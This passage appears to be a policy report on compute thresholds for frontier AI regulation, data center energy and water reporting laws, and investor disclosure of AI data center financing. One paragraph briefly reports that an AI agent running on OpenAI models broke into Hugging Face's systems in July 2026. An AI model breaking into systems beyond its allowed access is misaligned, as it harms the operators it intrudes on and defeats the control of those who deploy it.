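According to Mondaq's summary of SB 53, the main duties of large developers are to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks, send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, and disclose critical safety incidents. The law exempts certain sensitive reports from public-records requests. New York also requires developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

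Because the EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, some models are classified as having systemic risk in the EU but not as frontier models in the two states. Llama 3 405B is an example if RTR's estimate is right. Because of the states' revenue test, a well-funded start-up with little revenue could also train a model above 10^26 operations and avoid most of the duties there, while in the EU its model would have the same status as one from Google.

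### The federal bill and the White House accord

Federal legislation could replace the state thresholds. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill covering many areas of AI policy. Its safety rules applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that had trained the most powerful models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft required these companies to hire licensed auditors every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

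Obernolte introduced the safety provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill sets duties by what a system can do. The sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size. Both accounts mention audits and incident reports, but neither mentions reporting compute.

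By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Politico's account, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), describes more incident reporting and new disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but does not mention compute. It is unclear from these accounts whether the bill's definition of a frontier model includes a number of operations. They suggest that neither version would revive the reports on training runs and clusters that Biden's order required. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws, so the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York could survive it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but expects divided government to make their scope and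 timing uncertain.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments do not include reporting compute.

### How common numerical thresholds are

Few other governments use such thresholds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. Seventeen of the twenty define general-purpose AI or a subtype such as generative AI. Fifteen of these identify the models by a written description, the kind of content they produce, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also use a quantitative threshold,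 and both let an authority designate further models.

Schwab and colleagues chose the sample partly for its regional spread and for the languages the team could read, so two in twenty is not an estimate for the whole world. One likely reason for the low number is that a threshold near the frontier would cover no domestic company in any of these places. The survey counts a developer as being at the frontier if estimates put one of its models above 10^26 operations, which excludes even Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Such a threshold would apply only to foreign companies, and a government needs a market as important as the EU's to make them comply.

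### Does training compute predict risk?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is a poor guide to risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes her view as being that the relationship between the two is unstable and that a model with more training compute is not always riskier. Better algorithms, distillation and inference compute can all weaken the relationship.

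An efficiently designed model can approach the frontier of its day without reaching a compute threshold meant to identify frontier models. The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. The architecture formula, applied to the active parameters, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run, or about a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and similar scores on them do not establish similar risk.

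Distillation can widen the gap because the EU count leaves out the training of the parent model, which generates text to train a smaller one. Suppose a developer uses a parent the size of Llama 3 405B to generate a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text and nine trillion other tokens takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about a quarter of the threshold, while training the parent took almost four times the threshold. The count does not measure how much of the parent's ability the smaller model acquires, which depends on the task.

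Inference compute raises a different problem because it is used after training, when a developer or user runs the model. A model can generate many answers and select the best one, or reason for longer before it answers. Ansari suggests, with illustrative rather than measured numbers, that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough computation at inference. The EU threshold, Biden's order and the UK's proposed frontier rules do not address inference by users. Ansari says they do not address inference at all, but the European count includes inference that generates private training data. It should therefore capture part of the compute used in newer training methods, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a problem.

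### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure. They argue that a threshold should be a first filter for models that deserve closer examination, and that evaluations should then determine which precautions each of those models needs. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. Compute is also inexpensive to calculate, and a threshold exempts the great majority of developers without anyone having to examine their models.

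The EU's system comes close to this design, but it is better at correcting the classification of harmless models above the threshold than at finding dangerous models below it. The provider of a harmless model has a strong reason to contest its classification, but a provider whose dangerous model is below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission. To learn about such a model and designate it, the Commission relies on a small office, its scientific panel and outside complaints. The objections about efficient design and distillation concern dangerous models below the threshold, so they apply even to a threshold used only as a filter.

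Soares describes how an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's most advanced models were presumably trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have selected them for scrutiny. But no one could have used their training compute to predict the break-in, which depended on how the agent was set up and what it had access to. Only the evaluations and incident reports that follow from the threshold could have addressed those factors.

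### Raising or supplementing the thresholds

Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. The Commission can already change the number, but the Act contains no formula or schedule for doing so. Training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and at that rate a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only about 20 months of growth. Raising it would also make the second kind of error more common, since more efficient models would fall below it. By the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no EU developer had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP by July 2026. At that level, the presumption would therefore cover only foreign companies, which could strengthen American complaints about discrimination.

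Other proposals add a second, financial test. Anthropic's framework for a federal law, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory that has not yet sold much, which a revenue test alone would miss. But a company must still train a very large model to be covered, so the framework would not apply to a developer that reaches dangerous capabilities with little compute.

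Capability tests address that problem more directly. Pistillo and colleagues, as summarized by Ansari, want to keep compute thresholds but combine them with evaluations and monitoring after release. The European Commission is also looking for other criteria and may add benchmarks. But to find dangerous models below the threshold, an authority would have to test some models whose developers don't currently have to notify it. It could, for example, give a short capability test to models trained with, say, 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and impose full duties only on developers whose models score near the frontier. This range would include DeepSeek V3 and the distilled model in the example above, though developers could distill smaller models that fall below it.

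A threshold is harder to write for inference than for training, because a training run is one large job while inference consists of enormous numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Ansari warns that monitoring individual queries would intrude on users' privacy. The total amount of inference is easier to observe, because running a model intensively for many users requires many chips. A duty to report clusters, like the one in Biden's order, would show who has those chips, whether they use them for training or inference.

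## Energy and water reporting by data centers

Governments in Europe and the United States require, or plan to require, reports on the electricity and water that data centers use, so that they can plan the grid, protect water supplies and reduce emissions. Most of the rules therefore apply to data centers whether or not they run AI, and the thresholds are low enough to include the largest AI clusters. No US federal law requires the owner of a large AI cluster to report the cluster's computing power.

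### The European database

The EU has collected energy and water reports from data centers since 2024 under its Energy Efficiency Directive, which it revised in 2023. The directive covers data centers whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 390 H100 chips at 1.27 kilowatts each. It exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. The first reports were due on September 15, 2024, and later ones are due every May 15.

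A 2024 Commission regulation lists the indicators that operators report. They include installed power, floor area, water use, reused waste heat, renewable energy, and the energy consumption of both the whole site and its computing equipment. Operators also report server and storage capacity and the volume of data entering and leaving the site. Server capacity is the closest thing to a measure of compute in any of these energy rules, but it is not in FLOP/s and does not identify AI chips. The traffic figures could hint at whether a site mainly trains models or serves users, but only very roughly, because they are yearly totals.

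The EU database shows the public only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. The directive requires operators to publish their data except where the law protects trade secrets, but the regulation treats figures for individual sites as confidential. Many operators filed nothing in the first round, so the totals covered only part of the industry. Customers and journalists could identify the missing operators if the EU published a list of filers, but with only totals available, that task falls to the authorities.

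### California's AB 1577

California's Assembly Bill 1577 (AB 1577) was initially very similar to the European scheme. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) reproduces the text of January 2026, which exempted facilities below 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity. Its indicators were also nearly the same as the EU's, including the temperature of the waste heat. Owners would have filed every month and could have reused a report prepared under another jurisdiction's law if it met California's requirements.

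Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower version on September 21, 2026, along with six other data center bills. It takes effect in January 2027 and applies to sites with an electrical capacity of 10 MW or more, which could power about 7,000 H100s. Mondaq describes three sets of disclosures:

- **With a permit application:** the owner or operator gives the local agency its best estimates of annual energy use, on-site generation and noise at the property line.
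- **When the site receives power:** the California Energy Commission gets the site's name, address, operator, floor area, expected peak demand and expected on-site generation.
- **Every year after that:** the commission gets the maximum load, installed computing capacity, total energy use, PUE, refrigerants, fuel burned on site and energy storage, normally broken down by month.

Existing data centers must file the annual reports too. The law exempts several kinds of public facility, including publicly funded research and national security sites. It sets no deadline for the commission to create the reporting system, so it could be some time before data centers file their first annual reports. The commission will publish the results only in anonymous, aggregated form, and from 2029 it must use them to project the industry's electricity demand.

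According to Mondaq, California's environmental review process would already reveal most of the permit-stage information. The new law makes developers provide it earlier, when a city or county can still ask for changes without much disruption. This early disclosure is probably more useful to residents than the annual reports, which they will see only as statewide or regional figures.

It is unclear whether AB 1577 still covers water. The National Law Review's overview of the seven laws includes water consumption among the data that operators must send to the commission, but Mondaq's detailed list does not. The January text included water, so the overview may reflect an earlier version. Two companion laws cover water in any case. AB 2619 requires operators to give their water supplier an estimate of their water use before they first apply for a business license, and to report actual use when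 they renew it. AB 2469 bars cities and counties from approving a data center without a water supply assessment. From 2028, applicants will also need a plan for five levels of drought.

Newsom had vetoed similar legislation in 2025, including AB 93, a bill on water use. In his veto message, he wrote that he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements on the industry without understanding their effect on businesses and consumers. Political pressure and rising consumer costs led to the broader package a year later, according to the National Law Review's *California Signs Sweeping Data Center Energy Laws*. Although their 10 MW threshold spares smaller operators, the 2026 laws require far more operational detail than a report on water, so Newsom's objection does not seem to have been one of principle.

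The same article puts the total demand of California's data centers at about 1,000 MW. The New Carlisle campus alone has slightly more IT power than that. AB 1577's requirements will therefore apply to few of the largest AI sites unless other states copy them. Caltech's March 2026 collection includes bills on data centers' water use in 15 states. Colorado's bill, for example, would have required new data centers with a peak load above 30 MW to report publicly on their electricity and water each year.

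### The federal survey and the grid-cost law

The federal government does not know how much electricity data centers use. Truthdig's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest* explains that federal surveys of utilities divide customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation groups, with no separate count for data centers. Researchers have therefore had to estimate their consumption. A Harvard-led team cataloged 403 of the largest US facilities and put their use at about 82 terawatt-hours a year, or 2% of the country's electricity.

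Such estimates can differ greatly from utilities' own figures. The 142 Virginia sites in the team's count used about 15% of the electricity sold in the state, while Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two percentages have different denominators because Dominion does not supply the whole state. But the team's figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted only facilities they could verify.

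In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, to collect the data. Their letter cites the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which lets the agency require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". The senators also recommended that the EIA publish what it collects.

On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects about 1,400 filers and is taking comments until January 26, 2027. The survey's threshold is a tenth of California's threshold, and a site at that level could run about 700 H100 chips. The survey has a firmer legal basis than the quarterly reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security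 (BIS) proposed in 2024, because measuring energy consumption is the EIA's ordinary work.

A separate federal law may provide a second set of figures. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Its main provisions on data centers make them pay the transmission costs that regulators assign to them. The Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) reports that Section 2114 of the September draft also required new reporting on data center load and defined data centers by their main purpose, so a factory with its own server room would not count. When the Senate passed the bill in November, Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, cited a sponsor's fact sheet stating that utilities would have to report electricity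 sold to data centers separately.

The signed law therefore probably includes a reporting duty, and the duty probably falls on utilities. But Section 2114 could have changed after the September draft, as other parts of the text did. The draft gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) 270 days to revise its pricing policy and another 270 to propose a rule, while the signed law gives it 90 days to propose rules on sharing grid costs.

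If both the survey and the utility reports go ahead, the EIA could compare them. Operators would report how much electricity their sites used and utilities would report how much they sold, so a false total would go unnoticed only if both companies misreported. The comparison would not work for power that operators generate themselves. xAI, for example, ran gas turbines at Colossus before it had a full grid connection. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can’t Manage What We Can’t Measure*, 20 of the turbines had no permits, and outsiders learned of this only because civil society groups commissioned flights over the site. AB 1577 requires operators to report on-site generation and fuel, but California would need its own way to check those numbers.

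### Bills for public reports on each site

Several bills in Congress would go further than the EIA's survey by making data for individual sites public. H.R. 9183, which Representative Don Beyer introduced with Nanette Barragán in June 2026, covers facilities above 50 MW that house equipment for AI training, inference or deployment. Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version, S. 4727, a day later. Operators would report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, and the agency would post the reports without confidential commercial information.

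If an operator failed to report, the EPA would first ask it to correct the problem, and could impose a penalty once the report was six months overdue. The bill does not set the amount of the penalty. It also authorizes no additional money for the agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 2024 Senate bill had proposed only a voluntary system.

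Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, S. 5054, is much more specific. It would cover any data center with a power demand of 25 MW or more, whether or not it runs AI. Operators would report monthly water and electricity use, peak demand, PUE, emissions, long-term power contracts, and the capacity and fuel of backup generators. The Department of Energy and the EPA would publish the reports and could ask utilities and water authorities for the same information, which would give the agencies an independent check on the operators' figures. The AI laws in the previous section mostly lack such a check.

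Operators that negligently failed to file would face penalties of up to $50,000 a day. The maximum for knowing failures and false reports would be $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of a large AI campus, but probably enough to make filing the cheaper choice. States could choose to collect the reports and impose fines themselves, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill does not specify which federal agency would collect penalties in the other states.

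The bill would also restrict bonus depreciation, a tax rule that lets companies deduct much of the cost of equipment in the year they start using it. AI data centers would lose this benefit unless they had a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for green buildings, or met an equivalent standard. Eligibility would not depend on following the reporting rules, so an operator with a certified building would keep the deduction even if it were fined for failing to report. The restriction would apply if at least 20% of a facility is "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence", but the bill does not specify whether that means floor area, power or computing time.

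| Rule | Threshold | H100s at the threshold | Who receives the reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | 500 kW of computing equipment | About 390 | EU database | In force |
| EIA survey | 1 MW | About 700 | EIA | Proposed |
| California AB 1577 | 10 MW | About 7,000 | Energy Commission and local agencies | In effect from January 2027 |
| Warner's bill (S. 5054) | 25 MW | About 18,000 | Department of Energy and EPA, or states | Introduced |
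| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727 | Over 50 MW | About 36,000 | EPA | Introduced |

All of these thresholds are below the size of the clusters in Biden's order. A cluster of H100s at the order's limit, with speed measured at 16-bit precision, would need about 140 MW. If chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate, a cluster of the same speed would need less than 50 MW in about three and a half years. The 50 MW threshold could also miss many large sites today. The 403 facilities in the Harvard-led study draw an average of about 23 MW each, but H.R. 9183 counts peak loads, which would be higher.

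None of the three bills is likely to pass soon. They lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, where Barragán sits on one of the committees responsible for her bill. A more modest House bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop best practices for measuring data center energy use. It cleared committee in June, according to AIP's *Data Center Energy Measurement and Standards Act* (2026).

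### Nondisclosure agreements with local governments

Developers often negotiate with a county before residents know that anyone wants to build there. They use shell companies, code names and nondisclosure agreements, and in some places officials have signed agreements that stop them from discussing a project. *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers*, published by Tom's Guide, reports on a count by researchers at the University of Mary Washington. Of the 31 localities in Virginia that had a data center or plans for one, 25 had signed such agreements, and the researchers warned that the true number could be higher. The count does not distinguish agreements that hide a buyer's name for a few weeks from the much more harmful ones that hide expected water use until the permit vote.

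Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order on August 18, 2026 that forbids state agencies under his authority from signing nondisclosure agreements with data center developers. The order also removes AI data centers from the state's fast-track permitting program and requires more public disclosure before projects proceed. The ban covers only state agencies, so a similar order in Virginia would not have stopped the 25 localities there from signing their agreements.

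Warner's bill would void any clause in a local agreement that kept a utility, water authority or local government from passing on information the bill requires. Parties could still agree to keep everything else secret, including the name of the company that will rent the site, since the bill does not require operators to report their tenants. The first disclosure would be due 180 days before a data center starts operating, which is late for residents because much of the building may already be up. AB 1577's estimates are due earlier, with the permit application, when the local agency can still refuse it.

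An Oklahoma law that took effect in July 2026 instead requires data center developers, owners and operators to inform the state's utility regulator, the county commissioners and the owners of adjoining land within 60 days after buying a site, according to KGOU's *Stitt signs bill to prevent higher utility costs from data centers* (2026). This lets developers keep their plans private while they negotiate the price, when secrecy helps them most. Microsoft voluntarily went further, announcing in 2026 that it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments.

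### Trade secrets, site security and grid planning

Companies have a reasonable case for secrecy before they buy land. A seller who knows that a large technology company needs a particular field will raise the price, and a competitor who learns of the plan might bid for the same field or grid connection. The case weakens after the purchase, when the developer wants public permission, new power lines and often tax breaks, because residents can't judge the deal without knowing the size of the project.

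Operators also argue that energy figures reveal trade secrets, and the January text of AB 1577 justified its limits on public access by the need to protect "confidential and proprietary information". Publishing peak power would reveal fairly little about the largest sites, because Epoch AI and others already estimate it from outside. A competitor could learn more from monthly consumption. If a site with a peak load of 100 MW uses 60,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, its average load is about 83 MW, so the competitor learns that the site was busy most of the time. Warner's bill would also make public the length and size of power contracts, from which a rival could work out when a supply of electricity will become available.

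Site security is a more convincing objection to parts of Warner's bill than to public reporting in general. A large data center is hard to hide, so publishing its address reveals little. But publishing the amount of fuel stored for its backup generators could help a saboteur estimate how long the site would keep running after an attack on its power line. Grid planners and emergency services may need that number, but the public does not. Warner's bill excludes data centers that the federal government owns and uses exclusively, and allows national security exemptions for those that serve both the government and others. It has no similar exemption for private AI sites, even though they might hold model weights that a foreign government would like to steal or destroy.

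Grid operators, however, need accurate demand forecasts to avoid both blackouts and paying for power plants they do not need. Utilities know how much power a site draws in total, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that they also need to know how much goes to computing and how much to cooling. Cooling demand rises in a heat wave, while computing demand may jump when a developer releases a new model.

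Annual reports can help with tasks such as forecasting how many power plants a region will need in five years, but they do little for sudden changes. In 2024, 60 data centers in Virginia went offline at once, and the local utility and grid operators had to take emergency action to prevent wider outages. To prepare for such events, operators need to know how a site's equipment reacts in the seconds after a disturbance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) proposes that data centers provide simulation data, protection settings and real-time consumption under the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. The data would not have to be public for grid operators to use it.

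Planners also have trouble accounting for projects that may never be built. A developer choosing between three utilities can apply for 100 MW from each, which makes the region appear to need 300 MW. SB 886, another of California's new laws, requires data centers to disclose in each grid application where else they have applied. The disclosure takes one line on a form and reveals little about a company's technology, so the trade-secret objection to it is weak.

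To address concerns about proprietary data, the group proposes that a third party anonymize the figures before the EIA publishes them. That would work for national forecasts, but the total for a county with one data center would reveal that site's figures, and a utility planning a substation has to know which site it will serve. It would make more sense to give grid operators detailed figures in confidence and to publish each site's annual energy use, peak demand and water use. California and the EU make less than that public, and Warner's bill would make more public.

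### Chips, customers and workloads

Even the most detailed of these reports would leave out most of what an AI regulator wants to know. None of the rules requires operators to report the type or number of their AI chips. Analysts can estimate the number from a site's power, but a 50 MW site could hold 36,000 H100s, a smaller number of newer, faster chips, or cryptocurrency mining machines. AB 1577 narrows the range a little, because installed computing capacity and PUE show how much power goes to the equipment itself, but the commission would still not know what that equipment is.

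The reports also omit customers. AB 1577 places its duties on whoever oversees the daily operation of the whole facility, regardless of who rents space or keeps equipment there. If a cloud company leased a building and rented its chips to an AI developer, the report could name only the building's operator. This is sensible for grid planning, because one company is responsible for each connection, but a regulator looking for large training runs would have to ask the cloud company for its customer records.

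A regulator also cannot deduce the workload from an electricity total. The 29-day training run in the earlier example would consume roughly 97,000 megawatt-hours, and a large inference service on the same chips could consume as much in a month. The total also does not show how efficiently the chips worked. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that estimates of the electricity behind a single query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. A site's total could help determine the electricity used per query only if the operator also reported how many queries it had served.

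The group wants Congress to have the EIA collect this missing information and separate training from inference in its energy data. A company that runs its own models on its own chips could probably report the two separately, though it would need a rule for classifying training methods that include inference. A landlord that only supplies space, power and cooling would usually have to get the figures from its tenants, so the EIA would need to extend the reporting duty to the companies that run the chips.

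## Disclosure to investors of how AI data centers are financed

Companies with publicly traded shares or bonds file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which contain some information about who pays for data centers. Energy reports do not include this information. Because the SEC's rules exist to protect investors, the filings report amounts in dollars, and a company has to describe a contract only if it matters to the company's finances.

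### Borrowing through a separate company

A company that wants a data center can borrow the money, build the site and own it. The debt then appears on its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. Several technology companies now use another method:

1. The future user and an investment firm set up a new company, called a special-purpose vehicle, whose only business is the site.
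2. The investors put in some cash, and they or the vehicle borrow the rest.
3. The vehicle pays for the construction and owns the result.
4. The user signs a lease in advance, and lenders count on the rent for repayment.
5. If the lease is shorter than the loan, the user may also guarantee part of the building's value.

In a lease-back, a data center's user transfers a site it already owns to another party and then rents it. The user gets its data center without borrowing most of the cost, and can leave when the lease ends. Lenders accept the arrangement because a company with strong credit has promised to pay the rent.

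### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta began building Hyperion, a data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, on its own. In October 2025, it transferred land and unfinished buildings to a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. Meta (2025) announced that the funds had put in about $7 billion in cash for 80% of the venture. Meta kept 20% and received about $3 billion in cash from the venture. Both sides committed to pay their shares of roughly $27 billion in development costs for the buildings, power, cooling and network connections. That budget does not seem to include the AI chips.

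Blue Owl raised some of its share by selling bonds privately to the asset manager PIMCO and others. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to Shin's *The growing financial risks from this AI boom*, so they mature around 2049. Meta's leases start in 2029 with a first term of four years, though Meta can extend them to 20. Bondholders therefore face the risk that Meta could leave in 2033, about 16 years before the bonds mature.

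A residual value guarantee covers much of that risk. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease during the first 16 years of operation, and certain other conditions hold, it pays the amount by which the property's value at that time falls below a set threshold. If a building with a $5 billion threshold were worth $3 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe $2 billion. The thresholds for all the buildings total about $28 billion and decline over time.

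The figures below come from Meta's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 (Meta 2026), except the amount for future construction, which is Meta's stated maximum exposure minus the other three amounts.

| What Meta holds or could owe | Amount | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% stake in the venture | $2.37 billion | Balance sheet, as an asset |
| Future share of construction costs | About $3.3 billion | Notes to the accounts |
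| Rent for the first four years | $12.31 billion | Notes, until the leases start in 2029 |
| Residual value guarantee | Up to about $28 billion | Notes, with no liability recorded |
| Maximum exposure to loss | $45.99 billion | Notes |

Meta's maximum exposure is about 19 times the value on its balance sheet, and two of its judgments explain most of the difference. A company must include a financing vehicle's debts in its own accounts if it directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and has a significant share of the losses or gains. Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus, but it concluded that the most important activity is finding later tenants or buyers, which it does not control. That conclusion is open to reasonable disagreement, because the campus needs no other tenant until Meta decides to leave. A company records a liability only for a probable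 payment, and Meta judged that it will probably not have to pay under the guarantee. Meta discloses both judgments in the notes to its accounts, so a careful investor can add the amounts back.

Meta may do more such deals. In March 2026, it approved a plan to transfer another $1.48 billion of data center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, to an outside company for joint development.

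### Guarantees and investments from suppliers

A company that sells the chips can also provide the guarantee. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee the value of nine buildings in Pike County, Ohio, where the developer SB Energy is preparing a campus for OpenAI. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a newsletter article based on the companies' filings, puts the limit on the guarantees at $105 billion. Nvidia also paid $1.5 billion in advance for SB Energy shares. Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in January 2028.

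A clause in the contract that an investor could easily miss lets a landlord sell a building along with its lease but keep the right to collect from Nvidia. The new owner and its bank would then bear the risk of the tenant failing, while any payment from Nvidia would go to the seller. Perera found the clause because SB Energy had filed the full text of the guarantee with the SEC.

Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, called this "circular financing" in a speech that Richter's *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (2026) reproduces at length. Chipmakers and large cloud companies have invested over $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy or rent chips from the same investors. Those sales are real, but they are weak evidence of demand from customers who pay with their own money. Brattle's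 *Risk Disclosure Lessons for AI Cos. From Dot Com Era* (2026) lists circular financing, dealings between related companies, and measures of revenue and earnings as the areas where AI infrastructure companies face the greatest disclosure risks.

### The SEC and the Federal Reserve in 2026

SEC staff had named AI data centers as an area of complex accounting by January 2026, according to EY (2026). On May 7, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said at a conference in New York that the financing of these sites had prompted many questions to the staff. *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (Iacone, 2026) reports her saying that one transaction can fall under several accounting rules, including those for leases and for investments in other companies. York said investors benefit when they can see how the parts fit together. Meta's note on Hyperion largely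 meets that standard because it describes the stake, the leases and the guarantee in one place. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Focuses on Investor Calls for More Private Credit Details* (2026) reports that York said in June that investors also wanted clearer information about private credit, meaning loans from lenders other than banks. Her remarks encouraged better disclosure but did not change any rule.

In July, two months after York's speech, SEC staff reduced the disclosure required for some data center bonds. Asset-backed securities are bonds that investors expect to be repaid from a particular set of assets. Since the 2008 financial crisis, their issuers have had to provide extra disclosure, examine the assets and keep part of the risk themselves. *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Trapanick and Carpenter, 2026) reports that the staff said in a letter to the law firm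 Latham & Watkins that a large group of data center bonds did not fall under these requirements. The reasoning is that a data center does not turn into cash the way a mortgage does as the borrower repays it. Katten's *Seth Messner and Glenn Miller Discuss SEC Data Center Securitization Guidance* (2026) notes that the letter is a staff opinion, not a new rule or law.

The exemption applies to a small part of the market so far. Issuers sold $15.5 billion of asset-backed data center bonds in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2020, according to Intelligize's *Data Centers Getting Easier to Finance, Harder to Build*. By comparison, the Federal Reserve counted over $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October. Some issuers may choose to disclose more anyway. GlobalCapital's *Cash for disclosure* reports that the market is considering SEC registration, and that one banker expects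 issuers to ask for a lower interest rate in return.

The Federal Reserve made the broadest attempt to total companies' financial commitments in its Financial Stability Report of November 13, which examined Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The seven companies had signed over $1 trillion in leases that had not started, plus over $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts that oblige them to pay whether or not they use what they bought, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers and others involved in the construction. High-yield bond funds and life insurers hold some of the riskier debt.

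Barr warned that such complexity can make nervous investors sell faster because "it is hard to know where risk resides." He was less worried about direct losses, since debt still pays for a limited part of the boom. Senator Warner's bill on bonus depreciation would make operators disclose power contracts, but it is not aimed at leases or guarantees.

### Why the totals do not add up

The Fed cautioned against comparing the $3 trillion with ordinary debt. Companies list future commitments at face value but discount the debts on their balance sheets to reflect the time until payment. At a discount rate of 5%, a $1 billion payment due in ten years counts as about $614 million today. The $3 trillion is also a maximum, because Meta and Nvidia may never pay anything under their guarantees.

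Capital spending, the figure that companies announce each quarter, leaves out most of their future obligations, as Mint's *Why Big Tech's AI spending is $3 trillion higher than it seems* points out. Blue Owl's share of Hyperion is not part of Meta's capital spending, although Meta will pay for the buildings through rent. The figure also depends on when companies pay their bills. Meta spent $19.0 billion in cash on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, and at the end of March it had unpaid bills for another $16.0 billion.

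One company's commitments are also hard to add up. At the end of March, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that had not started and $237.67 billion of other firm commitments, mostly for rented cloud capacity, servers and data centers. It signed another $24 billion of contracts in April. It might also have to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity, or less if the provider finds other customers. The leases presumably include Hyperion's $12.31 billion, which is also part of the venture's $45.99 billion maximum exposure, so adding that exposure to the leases would count the same rent twice. The totals can also change quickly. By October, Meta's leases that had not started had reached about $347 billion, according to The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*.

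Double counting gets worse when several companies announce the same project. Suppose that:

- a developer borrows $10 billion to construct a data center;
- a cloud company signs a $12 billion lease for it and orders $20 billion of chips;
- an AI laboratory agrees to pay the cloud company $35 billion for the computing power;
- the chipmaker invests $2 billion in the laboratory.

The announcements add up to $79 billion, but the site and its chips cost $30 billion. The total counts some of the same money more than once, even if each announcement is accurate. The lease repays the developer's loan, the laboratory's payments cover the lease and the chips, and the $2 billion goes back to the chipmaker through the cloud company. Even the Fed's total could include some of this overlap if one of the seven companies has agreed to buy capacity that another leases.

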